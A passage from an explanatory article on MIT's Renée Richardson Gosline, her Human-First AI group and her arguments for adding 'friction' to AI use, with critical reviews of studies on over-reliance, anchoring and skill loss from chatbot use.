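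Flagging true statements as false matters more as models improve. The experiment used a version of ChatGPT from 2024 or earlier, and models in late 2026 make fewer factual errors. Suppose a tool flags 80 per cent of false statements and 5 per cent of true ones. In a text with 100 statements, 20 of them false, it raises 16 correct flags and 4 false alarms. If only 2 statements are false, it raises one or two correct flags and about 5 false alarms, so roughly three flags in four are wrong and readers would have good reason to start ignoring them.

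They may do so anyway. Gosline told UNSW BusinessThink that "humans acclimate quickly", and she advised organisations to change their friction points over time. Acclimation could explain why the advantage fell from 31 per cent in the first summary to 10 per cent in the second, but the second task may have contained different errors, or the control group may have learned to look for them. Two tasks in 70 hours are too few to show what happens after months of daily use.

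Other kinds of friction cost more. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six versions of a chatbot on GPT-4o, each with a different obstacle. Their 24 participants wrote passages of 50 to 80 words with each version, with an ordinary chatbot and with no AI. Afterwards they rated how strongly they felt that the writing was their own. The ordinary chatbot averaged 2.00 out of 5, and every obstacle raised the score:

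| Version | What it does | Gain in ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | Replies only with questions | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Requires a prompt of 20 words or more and replies at half its length | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Gives one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Shows the answer for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
| User Echo | Makes users draft their own answer first | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Shows the answer only while users hold down four keys | 1.00 |

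All six also increased workload and time. Writing took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier. Writing without AI was faster on average than using any version, and it produced the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall of the text. People writing a short passage on a familiar subject could therefore have gained those benefits by not using the chatbot. Chen and Gero did not measure factual accuracy, and their writing tasks needed no research, so their results don't contradict the Accenture finding. They suggest that medium friction added little burden because it gave people useful information, whereas these obstacles mostly limited the help people received.

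Gosline told Stackpole that one of the most important times to add friction is when people write the prompt. The Accenture experiment did not test this, because its participants received prompts that were already written, but the study's Think Multiplier version added friction at that step. It improved people's recall of what they had written but caused the largest increase in frustration. One participant complained of having to supply 100 words to get 50 back. Another got past the minimum length by adding strings of repeated letters to an ordinary request, and a third pasted in the chatbot's own earlier text. People spent less than seven minutes with this version on average.

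## Her present roles and public arguments

Gosline has been at MIT for seventeen years. According to *5 things to consider when working with AI* (Brown, 2026), she leads the Human-First AI group at the IDE and is a senior lecturer and research scientist at MIT Sloan. MIT Sloan still listed her under both titles in November 2026.

Gosline's present post is not a professorship, but the press often calls her "Professor", as UNSW BusinessThink did. The consulting firm Analysis Group also uses the title, and so does even MIT's corporate relations office, in MIT ILP's *Prof. Renée Richardson Gosline*. She was an assistant professor in her early years at MIT, which may explain the habit.

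### The Human-First AI group

In 2022 Gosline was lead research scientist in the "Human-AI Interaction group" at the IDE, according to the BRITE Conference's *BRITE ’22 Speakers*. The group's present name was in use by 1 March 2023, the date MIT ILP gives for a project called "Human-First AI" with Gosline as principal investigator. Nobody seems to have explained the change, but the new name adds the idea that human interests should come first.

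According to *Human-First AI*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE), the group mainly uses experiments to study when people trust algorithms, how to prevent bias in algorithms, and how people and algorithms can learn from each other. The IDE also believes that human-centred AI will give companies "a true strategic advantage" over exploitative AI. The group's experiments with companies measure how accurately and quickly employees work. They don't test this belief, because an exploitative system might do well on both measures.

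The IDE names no member of the group except Gosline. Her co-authors on the Accenture experiment on highlighting AI errors included Yunhao Zhang, by then a postdoctoral fellow at the Psychology of Technology Institute, and Haiwen Li, a doctoral candidate at MIT's Institute for Data, Systems, and Society. MIT Sloan Management Review does not describe either of them as holding a post in the group.

### Teaching and outside posts

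Gosline teaches MBA students and executives. Her main subjects are responsible AI and the use of AI in customer experience (CX), which covers everything a customer goes through in dealing with a company. In 2021 she launched a three-day executive course on customer experience. MIT Sloan now offers it as "Breakthrough Customer Experience (CX) Strategy" and scheduled it for July and for 30 November to 2 December 2026.

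In May 2024 she won the Jamieson Prize, which goes to two MIT Sloan faculty members each year. It is the school's most prestigious teaching prize, according to MetroMBA's *MIT Announces Recipients of the 2014 Jamieson Teaching Awards*.

In 2020, according to a profile by the National Kidney Foundation, she became a digital fellow at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab and joined the scientific board of ideas42, a behavioural economics group. The foundation also says that her own diagnosis with kidney disease led her to study how brand strategy affects patients' experience and donors' decisions. She has also advised the foundation, though accounts of her role differ. BRITE Conference listed her on the foundation's board of directors in 2022, while Analysis Group lists her on the foundation's advisory board.

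Analysis Group lists Gosline as an expert clients can hire through the firm. She has consulted for companies on brand strategy, AI and human choice, and counterfeits, which she studied in her research on fake handbags. The firm gives no dates for her positions, and she may have left some of them. She has also presented her research to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the OECD, according to the Museum of Science's *AI & Human Behavior* (2025).

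### The book

Gosline has been working on a book for at least four years. In 2022, the BRITE Conference announced that MIT Press would publish it that year. MIT Sloan still listed it as forthcoming in April 2026, under the title *In Praise of Friction*, and there is no sign that it has come out since. The school's late-2026 notice of seven new faculty books includes none on friction.

The book is meant to explain how people can examine their decision-making to remove bad friction and use the beneficial kind. According to UNSW BusinessThink, she defines friction in the book as any deliberate pause or cognitive resistance that helps balance a system. That can't be her whole definition, because it leaves out bad friction. In the same interview, she illustrated the value of friction with a runner, who needs it to speed up and change direction and would slide out of control without it. She had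 already used the comparison in a keynote that Wladawsky-Berger (2024) described on his blog.

### Advice to users and to companies

Paul Andon, interim dean of UNSW Business School, conducted the interview at a business conference in Sydney in November 2025. World Business Forum (2025) had announced her as a speaker for its meeting there on 11 and 12 November. By 14 November, she had also given advice to ordinary chatbot users in Mashable's *ChatGPT dependency* (2025).

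She told Mashable that people should form their own opinion before asking a chatbot for one. In her view, people who routinely skip this step find it harder to think critically. The advice also makes sense as a defence against anchoring. If a manager expects a project to take ten weeks and a chatbot then estimates six, the manager has to ask why the estimates differ. Had the manager asked the chatbot first, six weeks might have seemed about right.

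Gosline also told Mashable that people who turn to a chatbot for advice and company miss out on the give-and-take of human relationships, and that talking to one on autopilot is a warning sign. Someone already on autopilot would find that sign hard to notice. She is more sceptical of self-discipline when she advises companies. "Beware of individual-level solutions for structural problems," she told Stackpole, and in Sydney she said that organisations should build friction into their systems. The two kinds of advice are compatible, since a person using a chatbot at home has no employer to add a check, but by her own argument the advice to individuals should work less well.

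She argues for building in checks because, in her view, people misjudge what helps them. "People aren't very good at knowing how much benefit they get from AI," she said in Sydney. The Accenture experiment gives this claim limited support. Everyone in it used AI, so its indirect evidence of overconfidence concerns the benefit of highlighting, not of AI.

A newer experiment better supports her case for built-in checks. Gosline's team worked with the Commonwealth Bank of Australia to test the effect of making people say why they were following an AI agent's recommendation before they acted on it. According to Brown, this reduced uncritical reliance and increased accuracy without significantly changing the time people spent. Unlike the Accenture highlighting, a request for reasons doesn't show people where the errors are, so any gain in accuracy probably came from their own thinking.

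Brown gives no sample size and doesn't say how large the gains were. She also reports that just asking people whether they were sure reduced their reliance on the agent, but this helps only if people tend to reject the recommendations that are wrong. If an agent is right 90 per cent of the time and an employee working alone is right 70 per cent of the time, an employee who replaces a random fifth of the agent's recommendations with her own answers lowers her accuracy from 90 to 86 per cent.

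In July 2026 Gosline presented her findings to more than 1,200 CommBank employees. According to the bank's own account (CommBank, 2026), she warned them against both blind trust in AI and blanket resistance to it. Even people between these extremes over-rely on AI, she said, because they get used to how easy it makes their work. She recommended "acts of inconvenience" to keep up curiosity and critical thinking. The bank's account calls her group the "Human-First AI Lab".

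People also get used to checks, so Gosline wants companies to keep changing them. Her argument is plausible, but neither company experiment seems to have tested it. A test would give one group of employees the same prompt for several months, vary the prompt for another group, and compare the errors each group missed. Changing the prompts also makes more work for employees, who have to learn what each new one means.

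She told the Sydney audience that a second AI can do some of the checking. Her team has programmed systems in which one AI reviews another's work and prompts the user to look again. This would be cheaper than the Accenture tool, which needed people to help produce the highlights. But two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and the user could then assume the text is correct because the second model flagged nothing.

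### Where the 60 to 80 per cent comes from

Gosline also said in Sydney that people anchor on AI-generated content, so "about 60 to 80%" of their final work mirrors the AI's suggestion. She gave no source, but the figure matches the similarity scores from the Accenture experiment reported in MIT Sloan Management Review.

Her version is broader than the evidence, which comes from one firm and one kind of task. For example, the number could be very different for people who did not start from a finished draft.

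A high figure also doesn't mean that people failed to think. If four of a draft's twenty sentences are false, a perfect editor would replace only those four, and her final text would still be about 80 per cent identical to the draft. An editor who replaced four true sentences and kept the false ones would get the same score.

### The warning about lost skill

Andon asked Gosline what happens to future leaders if junior staff let AI think for them. She replied that people who stop making an effort to think "lose the mental muscle" they need for situations missing from an AI's training data. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a month-long MIT Media Lab study in which Gosline had no part, partly tests this claim. It examined whether people who discuss news with a chatbot get better or worse at spotting fakes on their own.

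The researchers recruited 105 adults online in the United States and Britain, and 67 finished the study and passed its attention checks. The study had three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, participants first saw four news items, two real and two fake, each a headline with a picture, and judged whether each was real. They then discussed each item with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which argued for the correct answer, and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

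The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. This is not surprising, because the researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong in advance. Participants therefore had good reason to trust it. They did worse without it as the study went on:

| Accuracy without AI | Change from first to last session | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
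| Before using the chatbot that day | −6.8 points | −15.3 to +1.7 |
| After using the chatbot that day | −15.3 points | about −24 to −7 |

The second interval was calculated from the published test statistic. Only the fall after using the chatbot was statistically significant, and it came almost entirely from fake items.

The first row matters more for Gosline's warning, because a lost skill should still be missing when a participant returns two weeks later for the next session. The fall at that point was small enough to be chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall came at least partly from short-term dependence or fatigue, with some recovery between sessions. The 15-point fall was measured from the end of the first session, when participants had already used the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* makes the result sound worse by describing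 the fall as measured from before the study started.

But the figures don't show that the skill lasted either. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so they could be the same size. A real loss of 7 points in a month would be worrying.

A drop in scores would also be hard to blame on AI, because the study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot. People may have become bored by the third session. The researchers also spread only 49 news items over the three sessions, and their analysis adjusted for differences between participants but apparently not between items. A few unusually convincing fakes near the end could have lowered the scores.

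About a quarter of participants came to believe that the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes, while the whole group's accuracy fell. This resembles Gosline's claim that people misjudge how much AI helps them. But Rani and colleagues don't report separate scores for those 18 people, so some of them may have been right.

The study also bears on her advice to form an opinion first. Every participant recorded a judgement and a level of confidence before any input from the chatbot, but they still showed no improvement over the month. The habit may have prevented a larger decline, but it didn't make the conversations effective training.

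What the chatbot said may matter more, since people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* presents this as a reason to build systems that guide people through the reasoning. The finding fits Gosline's idea of friction, but the researchers looked at 21 conversational strategies, and with that many, one correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

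People whose chatbot asked how confident they were tended to do worse at spotting fakes afterwards, a stronger correlation in the opposite direction (−0.42). At the Commonwealth Bank, a similar question had reduced people's reliance on AI. Perhaps the Media Lab's chatbot mostly asked people who were already struggling, or perhaps the question makes people doubt themselves as well as the machine. An experiment that assigned the question at random and then tested people without AI could distinguish between these explanations.

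Neither result is strong evidence about the junior staff Andon had in mind. The Media Lab's participants spent about two hours in the study altogether, whereas an employee may use AI every working day for years.
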